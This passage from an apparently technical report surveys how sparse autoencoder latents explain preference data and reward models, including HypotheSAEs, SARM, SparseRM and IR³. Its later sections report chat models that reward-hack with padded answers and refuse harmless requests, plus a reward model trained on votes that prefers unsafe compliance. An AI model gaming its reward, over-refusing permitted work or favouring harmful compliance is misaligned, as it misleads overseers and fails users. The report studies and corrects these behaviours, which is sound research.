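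Selection is less demanding than the other tasks in that nobody has to know what the latents mean. A latent without a usable label can still show that two examples are alike. But selection doesn't distinguish useful concepts from accidents of the data. If a latent tracks the phrase "I hope it is correct", rewarding coverage would favour keeping some examples of it. Developers who want to remove such patterns still have to look for them separately.

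In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) use latents to choose examples for reinforcement learning, order them and group them into batches. They consider both which latents an example activates in the model and how training on the example would change them. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, this raised average accuracy by 3.1% over GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and reached the target accuracy in 42% fewer steps. Because the method depends on the model's own activations and gradients, developers can't simply substitute a separate reader model, as they can when only describing the data.

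## Finding which features predict a label or a human preference

Some datasets have a label for every text, such as a headline's clicks, a speaker's party or a rater's choice. An analyst can then ask which concepts predict the label. Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for this kind of open question.

### From latents to tested hypotheses

HypotheSAEs first trains a dictionary on embeddings of the texts, without using the labels. Movva and colleagues then fit a Lasso regression, which predicts the label from the latents' activations and penalises large weights:

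loss = average of (y − ŷ)² + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₘ|)

Here y is a text's label, ŷ is the prediction, and β₁ to βₘ are the weights of the m latents. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. If two latents carry the same information, often only one has a nonzero weight. The researchers adjust λ until 20 latents remain.

A language model names these latents, and each name becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. An LLM judge then marks which of the 20 concepts occur in each held-out text, and a second regression predicts the label from the judge's answers. This regression doesn't use the latents' activations, so a wrongly named latent can't pass just because its activations predict the label. A hypothesis counts as significant if it passes a Bonferroni correction for all 20 hypotheses in the regression.

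Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power a name can lose. They define a latent's separation as the difference between the average label of texts that activate it and of texts that don't, ignoring the sign. A concept's separation is the same difference between texts with and without the concept. For labels between 0 and 1, the two separations differ by at most

(1 − m) / q

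where m is the lower of the name's precision and recall, and q is either the share of texts that don't activate the latent or the share without the concept, whichever is lower. Suppose the latent and the concept each occur in 10% of headlines, so q is 0.9, and the latent's separation is 0.2. If m is 0.9, the limit is 0.11, so the concept's separation must be at least 0.09. If m is 0.8, the limit is 0.22 and guarantees nothing. Most of the effects in the headline study were between 0.09 and 0.16, so the theorem is a reason to want accurate names but can't replace the test on held-out texts.

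In an experiment on restaurant reviews, more accurate names for latents predicted star ratings better. Researchers generated ten names for each of 20 latents and compared the most accurate with the least accurate. The most accurate names together explained 76% of the variance in ratings, and the least accurate explained 61%. For one latent, the most accurate name was about disputes over bills or refunds, which predicted ratings, while the least accurate was about the restaurant responding to a complaint, which did not.

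### Headlines, reviews and speeches

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed each reader one of several headlines for the same article. Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each experiment and looked for concepts that predicted which one got more clicks. Headlines that mentioned pictures, embarrassing situations or surprise tended to get more clicks, while those that included a question for the reader or described work that helps a community tended to get fewer.

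An earlier study used language models to produce five hypotheses about the same headlines. Those five predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70. All 15 remained significant after controlling for the earlier five.

The label for speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007 was the speaker's party. Criticism of the Iraq war or of tax breaks for the wealthy predicted a Democrat, and discussion of illegal immigration predicted a Republican. Economists had previously listed 300 short phrases that marked one party or the other. Counts of these phrases gave an AUC of 0.61, which rose to 0.74 with 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret. For example, the phrase "oil companies" predicts a Democrat but doesn't show whether the speaker is for or against them,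 while the corresponding hypothesis is that the speech criticises oil companies.

The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts into topics by their embeddings. NLParam trains a neural network to predict the label through a small set of units, which a language model then names. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses, then uses the examples it gets wrong to propose more. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset:

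| Method | Significant for headlines | For reviews | For speeches | Total out of 60 | Time for speeches | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC cost more, even on only 20,000 of the 114,000 speech excerpts, because a language model has to check their hypotheses against every training text. HypotheSAEs uses a language model only to name the selected latents and check the names. Without that check, it cost $0.15 for the speeches and still produced 14 significant hypotheses.

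The comparison with HypoGeniC is not entirely fair, because HypoGeniC used GPT-4o mini to propose hypotheses while the other methods used the larger GPT-4o. It still predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, explaining 78% of the variance compared with 76%. However, its best predictors included disappointment with the overall experience, which is almost the same as a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

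Movva and colleagues also measured where their method lost predictive information. For headlines, AUC was 0.08 lower with the full dictionary than with the original embeddings, and a larger dictionary didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. For reviews, most of the loss came from replacing activations with names. For speeches, the only loss came from keeping 20 of the 4,096 latents, which suggests there were more than 20 patterns to find. An analyst can use the same measurements to decide whether to collect more texts, write better names or keep more latents.

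### Patterns that depend on the group

One of the strongest predictors of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which senators use to speed up business. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party manages most of the schedule. The phrase probably reflects which party was running the Senate, and might have predicted a Democratic speech a few years later.

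Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give a similar example in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. Mentions of national parks predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states, although the subject isn't partisan. They modify HypotheSAEs to look for differences within groups that the analyst chooses, such as policy areas or time periods.

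The main method subtracts each group's average activation and average label before the Lasso regression. If the groups were states, a latent for parks would stop predicting party unless politicians from the same state differed in how often they mentioned parks. The method also gives small groups extra weight so that large groups don't dominate the search. One test used two sets of congressional bills with known differences, and the relevant topics were rare in one set. The method recovered the differences with an average F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary Lasso.

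This method assumes that a concept predicts the label in the same direction in every group. If jokes help a response in one community and hurt it in another, the two effects can cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues give each latent a separate weight for each group. In their test with effects that reversed between groups, only the version with separate weights recovered the differences. Both versions require the analyst to know which groups matter, so neither protects against a confounder the analyst hasn't thought of.

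### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's in My Human Feedback?* applies this approach to preference data. Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if paired responses differ in the relevant way often enough for raters' choices to reveal it, and expressed if that difference predicts their choices. For example, a preference between secular and traditional values isn't measurable if every response in the dataset reflects secular values.

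The researchers studied seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The datasets include votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and upvotes on Reddit comments. In two others, PRISM and Community Alignment, raters received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the responses varied in different ways in each dataset.

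In PRISM, the responses came from 21 language models and often differed in tone or in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses meant to express diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Developers can check for such differences before paying anyone to rate the responses, because the dictionary doesn't require the raters' choices.

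To find expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each latent that has a usable name:

probability that the rater chooses A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the latent's activation, which is positive if response A shows more of the concept, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers rescale both to a standard deviation of 1. The weight β then measures the latent's effect with length held constant. Without the length control, latents that mostly track length also appear as preferences. Even with the control, structured formatting such as headings and lists is one of the strongest positive predictors on LMArena.

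### From a weight to a win rate

A latent for writing in paragraphs instead of lists has an average weight of −0.37 across Community Alignment's raters. If two responses are equally long and α is zero, A wins half the time when z is zero. Raising z from zero by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^(−0.37), or about 0.69, which lowers A's chance of winning from 50% to 41%.

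The paper reports a much larger change in win rate for this latent, −48 percentage points. This figure compares pairs in which A shows more of the concept with pairs in which B does, and leaves out pairs on which the latent is zero. The latent is active on only 16% of pairs. If all its non-zero activations were equally strong, with half in each direction, the standard deviation across all pairs would be √0.16 = 0.4 times that strength, so each active pair would be 2.5 standard deviations from zero. A would then win 28.4% of the time when it had the paragraphs and 71.6% when B did. The difference, about −43 points, is fairly close to the published figure, which comes from a separate regression that uses only the direction of each activation.

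Under this definition, a change of −48 points means that the response with paragraphs wins about 26% of the time, because the order of the responses is random. The figure is easy to misread as a drop from a 50% chance of winning to 2%.

### How much of the choice the latents explain

These are the AUCs behind the averages given earlier, for the five datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed in most detail:

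| Dataset | Latents | Embeddings | Reward model | Latents' gain over guessing, as a share of the reward model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The paper's figure of 67% is the average of the five shares. Calculating the share from the average AUCs gives 0.172/0.266, or about 65%. The five shares vary widely. On LMArena, a few readable concepts predict votes almost as well as the reward model does, but on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic about helpful and harmless answers, they don't capture most of what the reward model has learned.

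Part of the reason may be that the dictionary encodes only the responses. Whether a refusal is a good answer, for example, depends on the request. Adding combinations of prompt and response to the embeddings for HH-RLHF raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

Some raters in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. For 5,000 pairs, an LLM judge checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the four latents active on the pair. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% for four inactive latents chosen at random. This is good evidence that the latents often track things raters notice, but the 33.3% baseline means that many of the matches must be coincidental. The judge also ignored direction, so an explanation that praised lists would match a latent for lists even if the latent predicted that raters disliked them.

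Three machine learning researchers from outside the project evaluated 47 of the strongest predictors. By their median score, all 47 were clear and 41 helped them understand what the raters preferred.

### When raters disagree

Raters in most of the datasets prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences vary by dataset. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasises harms helps a response on Reddit but hurts it in Community Alignment. LMArena voters favour an informal tone, which PRISM's raters dislike.

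Developers often combine such datasets to train one model. The model may then learn a compromise that none of the groups wanted, or whichever preference has more examples. An analyst who looks only at the combined data could also miss these preferences, because opposite effects can cancel out, as in Xu and colleagues' test.

The raters can also be language models, which many developers now use in place of people. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the two responses in each of about 27,700 pairs that people had already rated. They trained one dictionary of 32 latents on all the pairs, so the same latents could describe the preferences of all three models and the human raters.

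All three models favoured responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people slightly favoured flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty. GPT-5.1 and Claude were also less favourable than people towards responses that fulfilled harmful requests. On questions about academic life, GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal answers than Reddit users did.

The 32 latents predicted the models' choices with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. Supervised methods, which learned from the models' choices before extracting features, reached 0.81 to 0.84. However, at most 6 of each method's 32 features had a name that passed the test, compared with 18 of the 32 latents. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore have readable descriptions of some of the models' preferences, but these descriptions leave out most of what determines the choices.

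### Relabelling votes on LMArena

The strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was against refusals, with a change in win rate of −31 points, so a response that refuses wins only about 34% of the time. In the pairs that activated this latent most strongly, one chatbot usually refused a toxic request while the other complied, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied. Avoiding sexual content also carried a 14-point penalty, which persisted after the researchers controlled for refusals.

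A reward model trained on these votes could learn to score unsafe answers higher. To test a remedy, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest activations of the refusal latent. They trained one small reward model on the original votes and others on data with some votes swapped, then tested them all on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25% on safety.

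The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe responses. Swapping 1,000 votes raised the score to 46.2%, a large improvement from a simple change to the data, although the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Performance on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. The experiment didn't include training a chatbot with the reward model, so we don't know how much safer that chatbot would be.

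Latents make such a repair practical because they point to particular pairs, but someone still has to decide that the voters were wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model refused a request for a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Some people would think the refusal was sensible, and others would think it prudish. Before swapping 1,000 votes, a developer should read a sample of them, including some near the cutoff.

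The votes also determine LMArena's rankings, so the researchers recalculated the scores with the same 1,000 votes swapped. Scores changed by at least 50 points for 16 of 30 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Personalising selected preferences

Average weights can hide disagreement between raters. The Community Alignment dataset records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each latent's weight varied from person to person. The weight for using paragraphs rather than lists varied most by far. Its average was −0.37, which favors lists, but the standard deviation between raters was 0.42, and an estimated 18% of raters prefer paragraphs.

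The researchers then personalised only this preference. They fitted a general model to raters with relatively few ratings. For each of the more active raters, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust the weight on paragraphs while keeping the other weights fixed. This improved the AUC on these raters' other conversations by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those with the clearest contrast between paragraphs and lists worked better than choosing at random.

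The improvement is small, and a model that could adjust everything might do better. But this method lets a company control what it personalizes. It can give users the format they like without also training the model to tell them what they want to hear about politics. Only Community Alignment had enough ratings per person for this experiment, and even there, adjusting many latents at once was unreliable.

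### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

An alternative is to ask a language model directly why raters chose as they did. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a compression problem. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge responses. The inverse problem is to start with the judgements and find a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those judgements as possible.

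The method has a language model look at each pair and propose principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the method keeps the principles that match the raters' choices more often than they contradict them.

Movva and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking each method's top ten features on five datasets and counting how many significantly predicted the raters' choices after controlling for length. The count was 43 out of 50 for the sparse autoencoder and 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both methods' features were in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Each method had eight significant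 features there on its own, but in the joint regression all eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's features remained significant, compared with four of the sparse autoencoder's.

The comparison gives the sparse autoencoder one advantage, because its features entered the regression as activations, while a language model had to judge from each principle's wording whether it applied. A feature can therefore predict choices from information missing from its name. HypotheSAEs avoided this problem by testing only the names.

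Inverse Constitutional AI missed some large effects, including LMArena voters' dislike of refusals and their liking for structured formatting. It tends to find broad principles, such as answering the question with specifics. This may be partly because it discards, by default, any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. That cutoff could remove niche preferences, but it probably doesn't explain the missed dislike of refusals, since the refusal latent detected refusals in 16% of LMArena's pairs.

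Extracting principles from ratings has the advantage of needing very little data. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a set of human ratings and extracted principles from only 65 pairs. Given these principles, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% when it chose the response it judged better. Sixty-five pairs would be far too few to train a useful sparse autoencoder. With thousands of pairs, it makes sense to run both methods, since each found significant features that the other missed.

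### Sustainability and the causes of a choice

In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability is associated with a 34-point drop in a response's win rate. The raters may have disliked these responses because they strayed from what the user asked for. When a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, one response recommends renting clothes to reduce waste. When another user wants help building a first website, one response begins with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

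Irrelevance alone could produce an effect of this size. Suppose raters care only about relevance, and an irrelevant response beats a relevant one 25% of the time. If two-thirds of the responses about sustainability are irrelevant and the rest are as relevant as their rivals, responses about sustainability will win 2/3 × 25% + 1/3 × 50%, or about 33% of the time. Their rivals will win the other 67%, so the change in win rate will be about −33 points.

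Relevance may not be the whole explanation, because the size of the effect also varied significantly with the raters' politics and country. This suggests that some raters reacted to sustainability itself. To separate the two explanations, an analyst could collect pairs in which sustainability is clearly relevant, such as answers about how to reduce a household's emissions, or edit responses so that they differ only in whether they mention sustainability.

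The Upworthy headlines have the same problem despite the random assignment. The experiments can show that one headline caused more clicks than another, but the two may differ in several ways. If the winning headline mentions both surprise and a video, we can't tell from the experiment which of them attracted readers.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) propose asking people about the reasons for their choices. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes and doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons. In their method, a language model suggests reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions. After each choice, people see what the model has inferred about them and can correct it.

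In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, a preference model made better predictions when restricted to these dimensions than to random ones, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further. The evidence is weaker for chatbot responses, which these experiments didn't include. The dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot responses, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains.

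Movva and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether their features cause people's choices, but reply that a reward model can learn a feature that isn't a cause. The model is trained only on the responses and the choices, so if responses that mention sustainability usually lose, it may learn to lower the score of any response that mentions it, even when the user asked about climate change. To prevent this, developers can add pairs in which the better answer discusses sustainability. A predictive feature gives developers a useful warning whatever the raters' reasons were, but they still have to test the reward model to find out whether it learned the pattern.

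## Explaining reward models and the behaviour they train

Preference data can't show whether a reward model penalises every mention of sustainability or only the irrelevant ones, so developers have to study the reward model itself, and sometimes the language model trained with it.

### A score as a sum of contributions

A typical reward model is a language model that ends in a linear head. The head multiplies each entry of the last activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. This explains little, because the individual entries are hard to interpret. If the head reads latents instead, each term of the sum belongs to a unit that may have a usable label:

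score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Here z₁ is the activation of latent 1 and w₁ is its weight in the head. The table uses the weights of three latents from a model of this kind, as reported in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. The activations are invented, for a response that calculates how much a credit card thief could earn and ends with a reminder to respect people's privacy. Weights and contributions are in units of 0.0001.

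| Latent | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | 3 | +24.03 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | 1 | +7.06 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | 2 | −17.54 |
| Score | | | +13.55 |

The calculations raise this response's score more than the harmful advice lowers it. A developer who thinks the penalty is too small could double the weight of the harm latent, which would change its contribution to −35.08 and the score to −3.99. Responses on which that latent is zero would keep their scores.

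The example uses only three latents. The real model allows 192 to be active on each response, so a full explanation of one score could have 192 terms, some without a clear label.

### Two early studies

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked inside language models for traces of the feedback they had been trained on. (This is Luke Marks, not the Sam Marks who commented on the DeepMind post.) They trained three small models to write positive text about films, with rewards based on a list of words that people had rated for sentiment. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that had changed most, and trained a linear model to predict each word's reward from the reconstructed activations.

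The predictions were poor. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.02 and 0.09, and only the highest value was significant. For one model, the predicted reward for "precious" was negative, although people had rated the word very positive. However, the predictions had the right sign for 76% to 92% of words.

In two other tasks, the predictor only had to tell rewarded text from unrewarded text, and it was right more than 99% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had used a language model to write more and less harmful versions of each text, and a model that had never received feedback might separate those just as easily.

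The researchers also tested whether the models relied on latents that seemed relevant to GPT-4 in the film task. They set these latents to zero while the models wrote. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 for one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 for another, but stayed at 1.43 for the third. At best, this shows that two of the models relied slightly on those latents.

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs (2024) directly studied a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. Riggs used sparse autoencoders that Jannik Brinkmann had trained on six of the model's layers. Riggs estimated how much each of a layer's 32,000 latents affected the score, using a fast approximation, then removed the 300 with the largest estimated effects one at a time and measured how the score actually changed.

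Removing a latent for "I don't know" raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02 and did not change the score of the rival response, on which the latent was inactive. The reward model also penalised web addresses so heavily that made-up ones scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score.

When Riggs changed the texts and the latents, the scores moved as expected. This is good evidence that the model relied on these superficial features. However, removing the latents usually closed only part of the gap between two responses' scores. Latents for film titles and famous names had also looked important, but Riggs couldn't find edits that used them to change the score.

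The training data may explain why the reward model gives lower scores to responses containing web addresses. One commenter counted 940 pairs in which "https://" appeared only in the rejected response, and 199 in which it appeared only in the preferred one. Another commenter asked whether developers could learn as much by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. Riggs replied that latents help to show what else an edit has changed. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also remove its final full stop, and punctuation affected this model's scores. The post does not directly compare the two approaches.

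This was also a weak reward model. Riggs attributed its weakness to inconsistent training data and an old base model, GPT-J, so newer reward models may not show such crude behaviour.

### Building the dictionary into the reward model

The weights in the worked example come from SARM, a reward model design with a sparse autoencoder in the middle. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes its two training stages. The developers first train a TopK sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using ordinary web text. They use only the last token of each sentence, because the activations there can reflect the whole sentence. They then discard the layers above the autoencoder, connect its latents to a new linear head, and train this shortened model on about 80,000 preference pairs, updating the head and the lower layers but keeping the encoder frozen.

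SARM calculates a score by summing its latents' contributions, without using the decoder, so reconstruction error can't create a gap between the score and that sum. Information that the latents miss can't affect the score.

The labels are a weaker point. The lower layers change after the developers train the dictionary, so a latent may come to carry different information. GPT-4o labelled the latents after the second stage, so the labels at least describe the finished model, but some fit loosely. The latent labelled as ethical considerations is active on an offer to answer any other questions. Two of the three examples for the calculation latent end with a boxed final answer, so it may respond to finished solutions as much as to calculation.

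The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with more parameters, and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Most of its lead over Skywork came from Ties, one of the six categories (79.6 compared with 71.7), and it was slightly worse on safety (91.3 compared with 94.2). When the developers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the overall score fell to 68.4. The trained dictionary therefore helps, although a model can achieve most of the score without it.

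The developers also used a measure from *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of reward models and safety, to choose the latent most closely associated with safe responses. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while other scores barely changed.

The rise was expected, since a larger positive weight must raise the score of any response that activates the latent. It is more informative that the other scores stayed the same, because this shows that the latent is active mainly on the intended responses. The paper doesn't report whether the model then chose the safe response more often.

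SARM's score relies on its latents by design, but that doesn't prove the score relies on the concepts in their labels. Suppose the latent labelled "safety" actually responds to apologies. A response that apologises and then explains how to steal a credit card would get the same bonus as a polite refusal. To test for this, developers would have to add and remove apologies and check whether the score changes. They should try several wordings, because *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models often give contradictory preferences after paraphrases or other edits that preserve the meaning.

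### A small head on selected directions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *SparseRM*, a reward model meant to take few resources to train. They leave the language model unchanged and use an existing dictionary for one of its middle layers. With a small set of preference pairs, they find the 128 latents that are more often active on preferred responses and the 128 that are more often active on rejected ones. They then project the last token's activation vector onto each latent's decoder direction, which gives 256 numbers. They train only a small neural network that turns these numbers into a score.

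With about 1,000 labelled examples and Gemma 2 9B as the language model, SparseRM was more accurate on questions about truthfulness than all the other reward models tested, and more accurate than most of them on two safety datasets. It trained less than 1% as many parameters as the other methods, which fine-tuned the language model.

A score from SparseRM is harder to explain than one from SARM. The small network can combine its inputs nonlinearly, so the effect of one input may depend on the other 255, and the score isn't a simple sum of named contributions. The inputs are also match values rather than latent activations. For the vector rebuilt by hand near the start of this report, latent 2 had a match of 1.6, but its offset kept its activation at zero. SparseRM would still use the 1.6. A label written from texts that activate a latent may not describe such values.

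The accuracy results support only a prediction claim, namely that these 256 directions carry information about which response raters prefer.

### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

Outside researchers may be able to use a chat model without having access to the reward model that trained it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward by comparing the chat model with its earlier version. In theory, if training rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version, the two are related as follows:

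reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training) + constant

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the constant is the same for all responses to one prompt. Suppose β is 1 and training makes one response four times as likely while another stays equally likely. The first response's reward must then be higher than the second's by log(4), or about 1.39.

The researchers train a network to score responses instead of calculating these probabilities. They give it five responses to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the earlier version, and train it to score the trained model's response highest. The network's score then serves as the reconstructed reward.

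They tested the method with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the real and reconstructed scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the same response scored higher on both in 84% to 88% of pairs. These figures measure agreement with the original reward model, including its mistakes, not with people. They also trained new chat models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original chat models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the new and original models were nearly equal.

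To explain the reconstructed reward, Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the network's last activation vector, h, just before its linear head. The head reads h and not the latents, so the contributions no longer have to add up to the score:

score = sum of contributions + constant + w · (h − ĥ)

Here w is the head's list of weights and ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction of h. The last term is the part of the score the latents leave unexplained. A small reconstruction error can matter a great deal if it lies in the direction the head uses.

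Suppose the network gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.8, but the latents and the constant account for only 1.4 of A's score and 1.7 of B's. Someone who read only the contributions would conclude that the network prefers B. Beigi and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising errors in the score when they train the dictionary, but they don't report how much of the score remains unexplained. Listing the remainder next to each response's contributions would be easy.

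### Removing the incentive for bad habits

Beigi and colleagues built their method to find reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what the developers wanted. They start with a few hundred known examples of responses that involve reward hacking. They treat a latent as suspicious if it raises the score of these responses and its average contribution to them is at least two standard deviations above normal.

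For a chat model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method gave 22 latents. GPT-4o's labels put them into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, the method gave 19 latents, including ones for standard refusal phrases and hedging.

They then trained the models further with a reward that penalised the suspicious latents. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful prompts rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The best existing method they tested reduced refusals of harmless prompts only to 14.5%.

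This is stronger evidence of reliance than SARM's test, because changing the role of the latents in the reward changed how a chat model behaved. A comparison with penalising the same number of randomly chosen latents would have made it more convincing, but the baselines don't include one. The method also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it is better suited to explaining a known problem than to discovering a new one.

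| Method | What the dictionary reads | What the developers train for the reward | Accuracy | Evidence about reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | A middle layer of the reward model | The lower layers and a linear head | 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model | The score depends on the latents by design, but not necessarily on the labelled concepts |
| SparseRM | A middle layer of an unchanged language model | A small network on 256 directions | Best on truthfulness, better than most on safety | The directions predict preferences |
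| IR³ | The last activation vector of a reconstructed reward model | A network that recognises the trained model's responses | 84% to 88% agreement with the original reward model | Penalising latents changes a chat model's behaviour |

### Finished answers mistaken for good reasoning

Reinforcement learning produces many texts that already have rewards. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to use such texts to find latents for good reasoning. They took 1,000 completions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards from a public collection, then trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts. They used the rewards only to choose the texts, not in the dictionary's loss.

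The researchers measured how well the latents separated the two groups with a silhouette score, which is near 0 if the groups overlap and near 1 if they are far apart. With all the latents, the score was 0.005. They then kept only the latents that individually distinguished the groups and plotted the result with UMAP, a method for visualising data with many dimensions. The score rose to 0.79.

Much of the separation in the plot arises because the latents were selected for differing most between the two groups. A general dictionary for the same model, trained on ordinary text, had no latent that met the selection criterion, and its 50 best latents gave a score of only 0.02. The clear separation therefore depended on fitting a dictionary to these particular 2,000 completions.

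The completions also differed in ways that had little to do with the quality of the reasoning:

| | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a boxed final answer | 99% | 69% |
| Closes its reasoning block | 100% | 83% |
| Median length | 1,211 words | 453 words |

A classifier that used only these three properties had an AUC of 0.70, and one based on words and short phrases had an AUC of 0.84. Many of the low-reward completions never reached an answer, so a latent for phrases such as "final answer" could separate high-reward from low-reward completions well and be mistaken for one that detects good reasoning.

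Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the solution is complete. Their figures show that completeness is a serious confounder, but not that it explains most of the separation. The AUC of 0.70 has a reported uncertainty of 0.20, and removing digits and answer markers from the text barely affected the word-based classifier. The groups may also differ in the kinds of problem they contain. A better test would compare complete correct solutions with complete wrong ones. Even if latents separated those two groups, that would show only that they predict correctness, not that the model relies on them when it reasons.

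### Following an agent through training

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and negotiate before they move. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, in two runs of 25 steps each, with 128 games per step. The two runs produced 6,400 trajectories in total, each a full record of an agent's game. The agent's results improved in only one of the runs.

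Each trajectory is about 50,000 tokens long, so nobody could read them all. The researchers sampled 900 from the successful run and processed them with Gemma 3 27B as a reader model, using a dictionary of about 262,000 latents. For each latent, they pooled the activations on agent-written text within each trajectory and calculated the correlation with the training step. About 60% of the latents became more active as training went on, so an increase alone does not set a latent apart.

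Many of the latents with strong correlations were not informative by themselves. For example, a latent for one kind of royal title gives little information about strategy. The researchers therefore had a language model label the strongest latents, rate how interesting each was on a scale from 1 to 5, and discard those below 3. The language model then grouped latents that described similar behaviour and wrote one hypothesis for each group. The researchers call this method Meta-Autointerp.

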